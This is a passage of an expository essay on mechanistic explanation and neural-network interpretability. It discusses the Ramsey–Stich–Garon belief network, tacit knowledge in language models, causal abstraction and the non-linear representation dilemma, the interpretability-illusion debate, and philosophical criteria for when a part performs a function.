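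Another way to save a decomposition is to enlarge the mechanism. The philosopher Megan Delehanty suggests counting an outside influence as part of a mechanism if it changes what the mechanism does. This works as long as the enlarged mechanism still has distinct parts. But in a densely connected network, a few such additions could extend the mechanism to nearly the whole network.

Silberstein has accused mechanists of making their view trivial. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a sequel to his paper with Chemero, he argues that if mechanists insist on localisation and decomposition, their philosophy is often false, and if they don't, little distinguishes mechanistic explanation from any other causal explanation.

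In a later paper, *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022), Burnston tries to show that the dispute isn't merely verbal. Burnston holds that a context-sensitive system can be explained mechanistically if researchers can discover the mechanisms by which it recognises a context and reorganises itself. Silberstein and his co-authors point to a heated fluid, in which the container and the temperature difference produce regular currents that then constrain the individual particles. They see such large-scale organisation as a reason to explain a system without decomposing it, whereas Burnston thinks brain researchers should keep looking for whatever brings the organisation about, so the two sides would give scientists different advice.

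Burnston's requirement also limits the number of contexts. For a group of inputs to count as a context, something inside the system has to respond to all of them in the same way and change the part's function accordingly. An observer's ability to group the inputs isn't enough. Nobody has shown that the system in the 100-input example contains anything that responds in this way.

### A network that stores sixteen sentences

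A similar dispute about artificial networks began around 1990. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to judge whether sixteen sentences were true. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". They coded each sentence as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Dogs were 11000011 and fur was 00001111, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111.

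The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 weights. If each hidden and output unit also had a bias, a constant added to its sum, there were 73 adjustable numbers in total. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't on the list.

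Ramsey and colleagues used the network to argue about ordinary beliefs. We talk as if people could gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that one of a person's beliefs can affect what they think or do while another does not. Inspector Clouseau might infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the village hotel is closed, from his belief that the morning train isn't running, or from both, and we suppose that one of these answers is correct. On this view, beliefs are separate states with meanings, and they cause other beliefs and actions.

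According to Ramsey and colleagues, the network contains no such states. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each helps store many sentences. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

They then trained a second network on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, but they saw no way to match the differences to the added sentence. Indefinitely many other networks could also store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues argue that these share no feature of their units and weights that would support generalisations about them. But we generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur. They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, ordinary beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance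 that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion is conditional, and they don't argue that human memory works like their network. The objection that the network is a toy therefore doesn't count against their argument.

Other critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur might be the pattern of hidden activity that the sentence produces, which in the first network was 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last for years, while this pattern lasts only as long as the sentence is the input. Another suggestion is that the belief might be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They reply that the dispositions for different sentences depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

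*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* denies that such networks show ordinary psychology to be false, comparing that inference to concluding that there are no tables because quantum physics doesn't mention them. The comparison seems fair if believing something only means behaving and reasoning in certain ways, but it is less helpful if, as Ramsey and colleagues maintain, we also think that each belief is a separate cause.

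The comparison of the two networks is the weakest step, because many of the differences may be due only to different random starting weights. Training a third network on the original sixteen sentences, from different starting weights, would have shown how much of the difference was due to the added sentence about fish eggs.

The list also has more structure than sixteen separate facts, because two features of the code are enough to answer every question correctly. The third digit is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. The codes for scales, fins, gills and eggs contain fewer than four ones, while those for fur, paws, fleas and legs contain four or more.

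| Animal | Fewer than four ones in the feature code | Four or more ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fish (third digit 1) | True | False |
| Dogs and cats (third digit 0) | False | True |

The rule gives the right answer for all seventeen training sentences and for the two sentences about cats that the first network had never seen. A network built by hand could follow this rule with only two hidden units. One unit would switch on for fish with a low count and the other for dogs and cats with a high count, and the output would be high if either was on. Each unit would have a clear function, even though neither would store "Dogs have fur".

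The trained network may work quite differently, but the example shows that a system can have a part for each function without having a part for each sentence. Ramsey and colleagues have a good argument against requiring a dedicated part for each belief, but a much weaker one against localising functions in general.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon concede that they can't rule out a hidden system of separate storage, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knew the system well could erase that sentence and leave the rest intact. If being able to erase one sentence alone counts as separate storage, their own network might store sentences separately too. It has 73 numbers to adjust and only sixteen answers to control, so some combination of small changes may well reverse one answer and preserve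 the others, though it would probably involve most of the weights. It is not obvious whether such a combination is a part of the network or only a way of changing it.

### Rules and common causes

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies had a different standard for saying that a system has internalised something. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned a hundred separate meanings, while another might have learned twenty words and a way of combining them. Both would understand the same hundred sentences. Quine had asked how anyone could tell which of several sets of rules guides a speaker if all of them fit the speaker's behaviour.

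Davies asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" (quoted in Budding 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). If one internal cause lies behind all the steps from input to output that a rule covers, the system has what Davies calls tacit knowledge of the rule, but if each step has its own cause, the system only behaves as though it followed the rule.

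Two small networks show the difference. Both take the same six prompts, three wordings of a question about where the Eiffel Tower is and three about the Louvre, and both have output units for Paris and Rome. The first network has two hidden units, one that switches on for any Eiffel Tower prompt and one that switches on for any Louvre prompt. The second is a lookup table with six hidden units, one for each prompt. Every hidden unit in both networks sends 1 to the Paris output, so both networks answer "Paris" to all six prompts.

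Now redirect one hidden unit for the Eiffel Tower so that it sends its 1 to Rome.

| Intervention | Eiffel Tower answers that change | Louvre answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect one hidden unit in the first network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Redirect one hidden unit in the lookup table | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Switch off the Paris output unit in either network | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Unlike the lookup table, the first network contains a common cause for the answers about the Eiffel Tower. The last row shows why it matters that the Louvre answers stay the same. The Paris output unit also contributes to every answer about the Eiffel Tower, but it would be odd to say that it stores the tower's location. Budding therefore expects a common cause to take part in all the steps of one type and in no others.

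That condition, read strictly, comes close to the dedication requirement, since a unit that also helped with one unrelated answer would fail it. Without any such condition, the whole network would count as the common cause of everything it does. A sensible reading lies between these extremes and must allow a cause to be a pattern across many units.

This standard also explains why the network of Ramsey and colleagues is a poor test of whether networks follow rules. Each sentence on their list has only one code, so "Dogs have fur" doesn't have several wordings that a common cause could connect. The rule about fish, by contrast, covers four true sentences, and in the hand-built network a single hidden unit is the common cause of the responses to all four.

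Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought*, objects that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables. That classification does seem wrong. The network of Ramsey and colleagues gave the right answer for "Cats have legs" without being trained on it, whereas a table of sixteen entries would have had no entry for it. A network may lack a single common cause and still share much of its processing between similar inputs.

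### Tacit knowledge in language models

Davies himself doubted that distributed networks could have tacit knowledge. He thought tacit knowledge requires inputs with related meanings to share a property that a single cause can respond to. In a distributed network, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" may produce different patterns that share no part representing coffee, so different causes might process the two phrases.

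Budding replies that the common property needn't be identical across inputs. Language models first turn words into long lists of numbers called embeddings, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Budding argues that this similarity is enough, because the model can then process related inputs in the same way.

Closeness makes common processing possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a lookup table could store separate entries for two very similar inputs. But Budding may concede too much to Davies. In most language models the first layer assigns a fixed vector to each token, so "coffee" starts out the same in both phrases and only later layers make it depend on context. For repeated words, the model therefore has the identical property that Davies wanted. Closeness is needed for paraphrases that use different words.

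Budding cites work by Kevin Meng and colleagues as evidence that a language model contains common causes. They edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly did not affect unrelated facts, as one would expect if the edit had changed a common cause.

The lookup table shows a gap in this reasoning. An experimenter could add a seventh hidden unit that switches on for any of the Eiffel Tower prompts and sends 2 to Rome. Rome then receives 2 and Paris only 1, so all three answers change, while the Louvre stays in Paris. The edit generalises perfectly, even though the original network had no common cause for those answers. An edit can create a common cause as well as reveal one. To show that the original network had one, the experimenter would need to disable something already there and find that all three answers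 failed together.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary and gives further reasons for caution. Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places worked about as well as editing where Meng's method had located the fact, so the method may not reliably find the relevant cause. If superposition makes the same units serve several facts, editing one fact may disturb others. In Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* (2025), an article about Budding's dissertation, Budding says that one could write a whole dissertation just on making sure that an intervention's effect is truly causal.

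Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a more ambitious claim in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that discoveries about how language models work internally make it hard to maintain that these models merely imitate language, but only when those discoveries are combined with a theory of understanding.

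Budding also notes that several layers of a network often do similar work, so a common cause may extend over many of them. Suppose two layers each supply the Eiffel Tower's location, and either is sufficient. An experimenter who disabled them one at a time would see no change in the answers and conclude that neither layer mattered. The existence requirement would be met, but the experimenter would have to disable both layers together to find out.

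## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network implements an algorithm

An algorithm is a functional analysis that splits a task into simpler operations and specifies which results each operation uses. A claim that a network implements a particular algorithm is therefore about what happens inside the network, and correct outputs aren't enough to establish it. Pairing the network's internal states with the algorithm's states so that the two sequences run in step isn't enough either, because philosophers have known since the 1980s that such pairings are far too easy to find.

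### Why matching states is too easy

Suppose a rock warms up over a morning, so its temperature is different at nine, ten, eleven and twelve o'clock. A simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we label the rock's temperatures at nine and eleven "A" and the other two "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. With different labels, it would go through A, A, B, A.

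In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. The philosopher Shagrir compares this with John Searle's claim that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. If Putnam and Searle are right, we learn nothing about a brain or a network from being told which algorithm it implements, because a rock implements that algorithm too.

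Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. The labels on the rock describe only what happened on one morning, but a system that implements a machine must also follow the machine's rules for states that did not occur.

Chalmers also considers machines whose state is a list of components. For example, a machine that compares two pairs of objects might store one result for each pair. A system implements such a machine only if each component corresponds to a part of the system and the parts affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test because our labels apply to the whole rock, and no part of it stores the result for either pair. On this account, a system can't implement such a computation unless its functions have locations.

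### The definitions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this idea precise by describing both the system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating it from other variables. Run(M) is the set of values that the variables of a model M take when we apply its rules in order. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules, usually with a constant.

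Let L be the low-level model, such as a network with a variable for each neuron, and let H be the high-level model, such as an algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if there are two maps, τ and ω, for which

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network after that intervention. The map ω turns i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ turns the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation must hold for every i on which ω is defined, so intervening on the network and translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. Both maps may leave some cases undefined, but τ must reach every state of the algorithm, and ω must reach every intervention on it that we want to consider.

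A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation that assigns the algorithm's variables to separate parts of the network, which exact transformations in general don't have to do. Each high-level variable X has its own set of low-level variables, Π_X, and a rule, π_X, for calculating the value of X from their values. The sets can't overlap, though some low-level variables may belong to none of them. The rules determine τ and ω.

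The remaining definition lets us redescribe the network before dividing it up. A translation replaces the network's variables with new ones without losing information, so each old state corresponds to exactly one new state. For example, we can replace the activities of two neurons with the components of their joint activity along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if it is a constructive abstraction of L after some translation from an allowed class C. Geiger and colleagues propose this as the definition of implementing an algorithm. How strict the definition is depends on C, which might contain only rotations or every possible translation.

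### A network with thirteen variables

Psychologists sometimes show people or animals two pairs of objects and ask whether the relation in the first pair is the same as in the second. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

An obvious algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 otherwise, sets B₂ in the same way for the second pair, and answers yes if B₁ = B₂. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that implements it. The network has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output, which makes thirteen variables. Let the inputs x₁ to x₄ be 0 or 1. The neurons of the first layer compute

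max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let a be the sum of the first two activities and b the sum of the last two. Then a is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and b does the same for the second pair. The neurons of the second layer compute

max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a, b

The output neuron gives these four activities the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

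y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means yes, and a positive output means no. If a and b are equal, nothing in the bracket is positive and y is 0. If they differ, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The negative weights matter when neither pair matches, because with +0.99 the output would be 1.98, which would incorrectly mean no.

To show that the network implements the algorithm, we let B₁ correspond to the first two neurons of the first layer and B₂ to the other two. Each variable is 1 if its two neurons have equal activity. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. We then take (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base input and (0, 0, 0, 1) as the source input, and replace the activity of the two neurons for B₂ on the base input with their activity on the source input.

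| Run | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Source input (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Base input with B₂'s neurons from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm predicts this result. B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1 on the base input, and B₂ is 0 on the source input. Setting B₂ to 0 in the base run makes it equal to B₁, so the output should change to yes. The intervention can't have worked by copying the source's output, because the network outputs no for both inputs without the intervention. Every other exchange of this kind also works, since the output depends only on whether a and b are equal.

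The match covers only activity that some input can produce. The first two neurons are never both 1, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If an experimenter forced both to 1, their equality would suggest that the first pair matches, but a would be 2 and the network would behave as though the pair didn't match. The rule for B₁ therefore has to be undefined in this case.

### Rotated subspaces in a trained network

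Training can't be expected to produce such a tidy arrangement. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a network on this task and looked for sets of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found none, but they did find the algorithm after rotating the space of a hidden layer's activity, so that the new variables were directions instead of neurons.

A two-neuron layer shows why a rotation can help. Suppose the strength of the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and the strength of (0.8, −0.6) does the same for the second pair. In the base input, only the first pair matches, so the neurons' activities are 0.6 and 0.8. In the source input, only the second pair matches, so they are 0.8 and −0.6. We want to change the second result without changing the first.

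| What we copy from the source | Activities | Strength for the first pair | Strength for the second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6, 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| First neuron | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Second neuron | 0.6, −0.6 | −0.12 | 0.84 |
| Direction (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the first neuron changes very little, and copying the second nearly replaces both results. Only copying the direction has the intended effect.

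The researchers found their rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. They first choose how many directions to assign to each of the algorithm's variables, then start with an arbitrary rotation. They carry out many interchange interventions along the rotated directions, each time adjusting the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output closer to the one the algorithm predicts. Afterwards they measure interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of new interventions after which the network gives the predicted output. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%.

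Like the refusal direction, a rotated subspace that passes this test meets the identification requirement, and therefore the existence requirement, if we accept rotation as a fair way to find parts. It fails the dedication requirement if parts have to be neurons. If parts can be directions, B₁ and B₂ each have their own directions, but the experiment doesn't show whether those directions are also used in other tasks.

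### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a simple translation, but the definition of abstraction-under-translation places no limit on how complex a translation can be. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit that solves the task in an unusual way. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. Another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No variable records whether the second pair matches.

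We can nevertheless define B₁ as D₁ and let B₂ be 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. B₂ then indicates whether the second pair matches on every input. To set B₁ to 1 under this translation, we have to set D₁ to 1 and replace the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. If C includes such translations, the circuit implements the two-step algorithm, though it is hard to believe that the circuit solves the task in two steps.

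Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. With no limit on the translations, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
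- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do. These are the interventions researchers normally use.

The second and third assumptions suggest how a translation could do this. Since every input produces a distinct pattern of activity, a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. When an experimenter changes one of the variables, the translation can convert the result back into a pattern of activity that leads to the predicted output. The translation then performs the calculation, while the network provides little more than a record of its input and a way to reach each output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

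The theorem shows only that such translations exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs, and compared rotations with non-linear translations computed by a separate reversible network. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the earlier layers contained its variables. With the non-linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even when the network still had its random starting weights.

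They then tested language models on a task called indirect object identification. A model reads a short text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango. The text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then uses that order to choose one. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. Yet with a non-linear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size.

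These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so a perfect score can't be evidence that it uses the proposed method. The score must come largely from the translation.

Restricting translations to rotations avoids this problem but may miss variables that a network represents non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a direction encodes which symbol occurred and the size of the activity encodes its position. A method that assigns each variable its own directions would miss this. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, but that may partly be because most researchers have looked only for linear representations. The dilemma in the title is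 that researchers can either assume that networks store information linearly and risk missing whatever they store in other ways, or drop the assumption and find any algorithm they like.

In the largest Pythia model, a non-linear translation with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task, whereas the score for rotations rose roughly as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues admit that this difference makes the linear assumption attractive, but they can't justify the inference formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Restricting translations to rotations therefore reduces the problem without removing it.

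### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition, which puts no limit on C. They hold that a causal explanation should let us control a system and predict what would happen if we changed it. Even a very contrived translation does that for the behaviour it covers. They conclude that a network may really implement a great many algorithms, but that the fact that it implements a given one usually explains little.

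An implementation is explanatory, they argue, because it helps us predict behaviour we haven't yet observed. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child does so by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we should also expect success with arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, we should conclude that the internal state we called "same" represented at most the sameness of shapes or faces.

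This standard also handles occasional mistakes. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly, while the simple algorithm wouldn't. We may still prefer the simple one because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair, and it may predict more about new cases. A perfect score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

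There is some evidence that generalisation can separate good translations from contrived ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear translation on sentences with names absent from its training data, it scored poorly. By contrast, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) used distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the order of the names in another language model, GPT-2 Small. The direction still reversed the model's answer 74.8% of the time when tested with new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The models and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results are what one would expect if the direction reflected the model's own computation and the non-linear translation mostly didn't.

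However, the new inputs have to differ enough from the training data. The non-linear translations that matched random networks also passed on held-out inputs of the same kind as their training data, so the usual check for overfitting wouldn't have caught them.

Geiger and colleagues are further reassured by how hard these translations are to learn, and report that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This overstates the difficulty, because in the experiments on pairs the failure concerned only one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of translation, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger translation network would have done better. Sutter and colleagues had no such trouble with the two-step algorithm.

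A more serious difficulty is that we can't yet tell in advance which translations will generalise. Geiger and colleagues say that the algorithm's variables should correspond to things "native to how the system works". They cite a study that used linear translations to predict how language models would behave on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes. That supports linear translations for those models. But they don't offer a general test of what is native, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks. Until someone supplies such a test, generalisation is a good way to check a proposed part but doesn't help us decide where to look for one.

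### Dormant pathways

Even a single direction can mislead. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have activities x, 0 and x, and the output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The number passes through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't.

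We can now run the network on 1 and patch in the strength of one direction from a run on 5. The direction combines the first two units equally, so it is about (0.71, 0.71, 0). Its strength is 0.71 on the first run and 3.54 on the second. Adding the difference along the direction raises both units by 2, which changes the activities from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried the number. But the direction's strength differed between the runs only because of the first unit, which has no effect on the output. The patch changed the output by activating the second unit, which is normally inactive.

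Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They searched the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream after that layer, looking in each for a direction that carries the order of the names. Earlier work had found that the MLP contributes little to the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output, so many directions in it can be disconnected from the output. For each direction they found, they measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

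| What they patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the residual stream, they defined the disconnected part of the direction as whatever three attention heads known to matter for the task can't read. Removing this part made little difference to the direction's effect, but the direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. They could even find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

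Dormant pathways may also explain why Peter Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is closely related to a common way of editing weights, so these edits could work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activity varies with the input, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may have a large disconnected part. They point out that the third unit in the copying network has one, although everyone agrees that this unit carries the number. Patching the unit without its disconnected part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

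The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, which is slightly better than the genuine one. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1. They expect this to make the genuine direction look even worse, but after rescaling both directions give 5.

| Direction patched from 5 into 1 | Whole direction | Without its disconnected part | The same, rescaled to length 1 |
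|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second units together | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues are right that the test can reject a good direction, though only without rescaling. In the copying network, the test fails to detect the bad direction with or without rescaling. This network is probably too small for the test, since its output depends on only one dimension of the hidden activity. In GPT-2 Small, the test did distinguish the two directions.

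Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% too low to count as finding anything. They object that the preference can fall a lot when nothing important has changed. For example, it falls by about half if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 Small's probabilities for the two names are rarely so close. On average, it gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. A 46.7% fall in preference would reduce this to between six and seven times, which is a real effect but usually not enough to change the answer.

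The reply's criticism of an experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other answer, and may be useless for any other fact. Atticus Geiger, who helped write the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which says that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits a small dataset.

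The remaining disagreement is about which units count as the network's parts. Makelov and colleagues concede that one can rotate the copying network's hidden activity so that the illusory direction plays the role of the third unit. They also concede that the MLP in GPT-2 Small might contain two active subspaces whose effects cancel out, in which case patching one would reveal something real. They think such cancellation is unlikely, partly because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP that lies between two communicating components. Their argument assumes that the units they study are meaningful, which is more plausible for a transformer's attention heads and MLPs than for three arbitrary units in a toy network.

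Both groups find the order of the names in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues scored about 70% there with a single direction, and traced much of the information to the attention heads of layer 8. No single head scored above 0%, and the two that earlier work had highlighted scored less than 20% together. The order of the names therefore seems to meet the identification requirement, but no single head carries it.

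## Criteria for saying that a part performs a function

Makelov and Wu disagreed about whether a direction that changes a model's answer must carry the information behind that answer. Biologists face the same problem when they say that a neuron or organ performs a function, and philosophers have tried to work out which experiments would justify such a claim.

### Mutual manipulability

A roundworm backs away when something touches its head. Some of its parts, such as the touch-sensitive neuron ALML, contribute to this reaction, and others do not. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a way to tell them apart. A part is a component of the mechanism for a behaviour if we can change the behaviour by intervening on the part, and change what the part does by intervening on the behaviour.

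*Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) describes experiments that scientists use to test whether a part performs a function. They can damage the part, stimulate it, or trigger the whole behaviour and record what the part does. Interpretability researchers use close equivalents when they ablate a part, patch it, or change the input and record the part's activity.

Each half of the criterion excludes a different kind of case. Blood flow in the brain changes when people do a mental task, but Craver argued that preventing the change wouldn't stop them from doing it, so the change isn't part of the mechanism. People can't complete words without a beating heart, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism for completing words either, because it beats whether or not they are doing so. A part of a network whose removal ruins every output may be more like the heart than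 like a component of any particular mechanism.

### Interventions on the whole

Craver took the idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether X affects Y, we have to change X without also changing Y by some other route. For example, an experimenter who wants to know whether coffee keeps people awake shouldn't serve it in a noisy room, because the noise could also keep them awake.

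Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant whose movement when touched consists of potassium ions leaving certain cells, the pressure in those cells dropping, and their tissue collapsing. The movement can't change unless at least one of these changes, but it doesn't cause the changes in the cells, because it consists of them. Touching the plant therefore changes the movement and the cells together, so it doesn't count as an intervention on the movement under Woodward's definition. If mutual manipulability is necessary for being a component, then nothing is a component of anything.

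One could avoid this problem by saying that wholes and their parts cause each other, as the philosopher Bert Leuridan does. The plant's movement and its cells would then affect each other instantaneously in a loop. Craver and Bechtel had rejected this view because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. For example, saying a whole sentence doesn't cause someone to say its first half, because saying the first half is part of saying the whole.

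Baumgartner and Gebharter instead add a second criterion, fat-handedness. An intervention is fat-handed if it changes several things at once. If every way of changing the movement also changes the cells, the best explanation may be that the cells make up the movement. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe a later theory, No De-Coupling, that relies on the same idea. The inference seems reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, since failing to separate two things doesn't prove that they can't be separated.

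### Matched experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that the experiments never required an intervention on the whole. They treat a behaviour as a process that runs from an input, such as a tap on the head, to an output, such as moving backwards. An experiment "on the whole" only sets the input. A component is whatever lies causally between the input and the output, and four conditions are together enough to establish that a part does:

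- Inhibiting the part while supplying the input changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- The part becomes active when the input produces the output.
- The part's activity is of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, in all these experiments.

The last condition excludes effects that depend on unnatural activity. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill it, but brushing the head never kills it. A researcher who steers a language model by raising a direction to ten times its usual strength may be making the same mistake.

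This account suits neural networks, where researchers normally set the input anyway. But Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that setting the input doesn't change the behaviour itself, if the behaviour is a relation between inputs and outputs. Changing that relation would require something like rewiring the worm's brain or, in a network, changing the weights.

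Craver and colleagues don't claim that every component meets their conditions. Removing one kidney, for example, may have no effect on the blood because the other takes over. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedals in place is necessary for riding, but stimulating it can't move the bicycle, and pedalling doesn't change it. A network's weights are like the bracket in that they stay fixed while activity passes through the network.

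These exceptions fit an earlier objection by Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, that Craver had described the evidence that something is a component rather than what makes it one. Couch preferred an account based on J. L. Mackie's work on causation. Roughly, a component is an indispensable member of some collection of parts that is enough to produce the result, even if other collections would be too. Each kidney then counts as a component, because it is indispensable to a collection that doesn't include the other.

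Baumgartner and Casini raise two objections to the new conditions. First, a component can fail them, so failing them doesn't show that something isn't a component. Showing that was half of what Craver had wanted. Second, the conditions can give the wrong answer. Suppose a system has two middle parts, P and Q. Q always copies the input, which is 0 or 1, and the rest depends on the context.

| Context | P | Output |
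|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 1 | 1 if P and Q are both 1, otherwise 0 |
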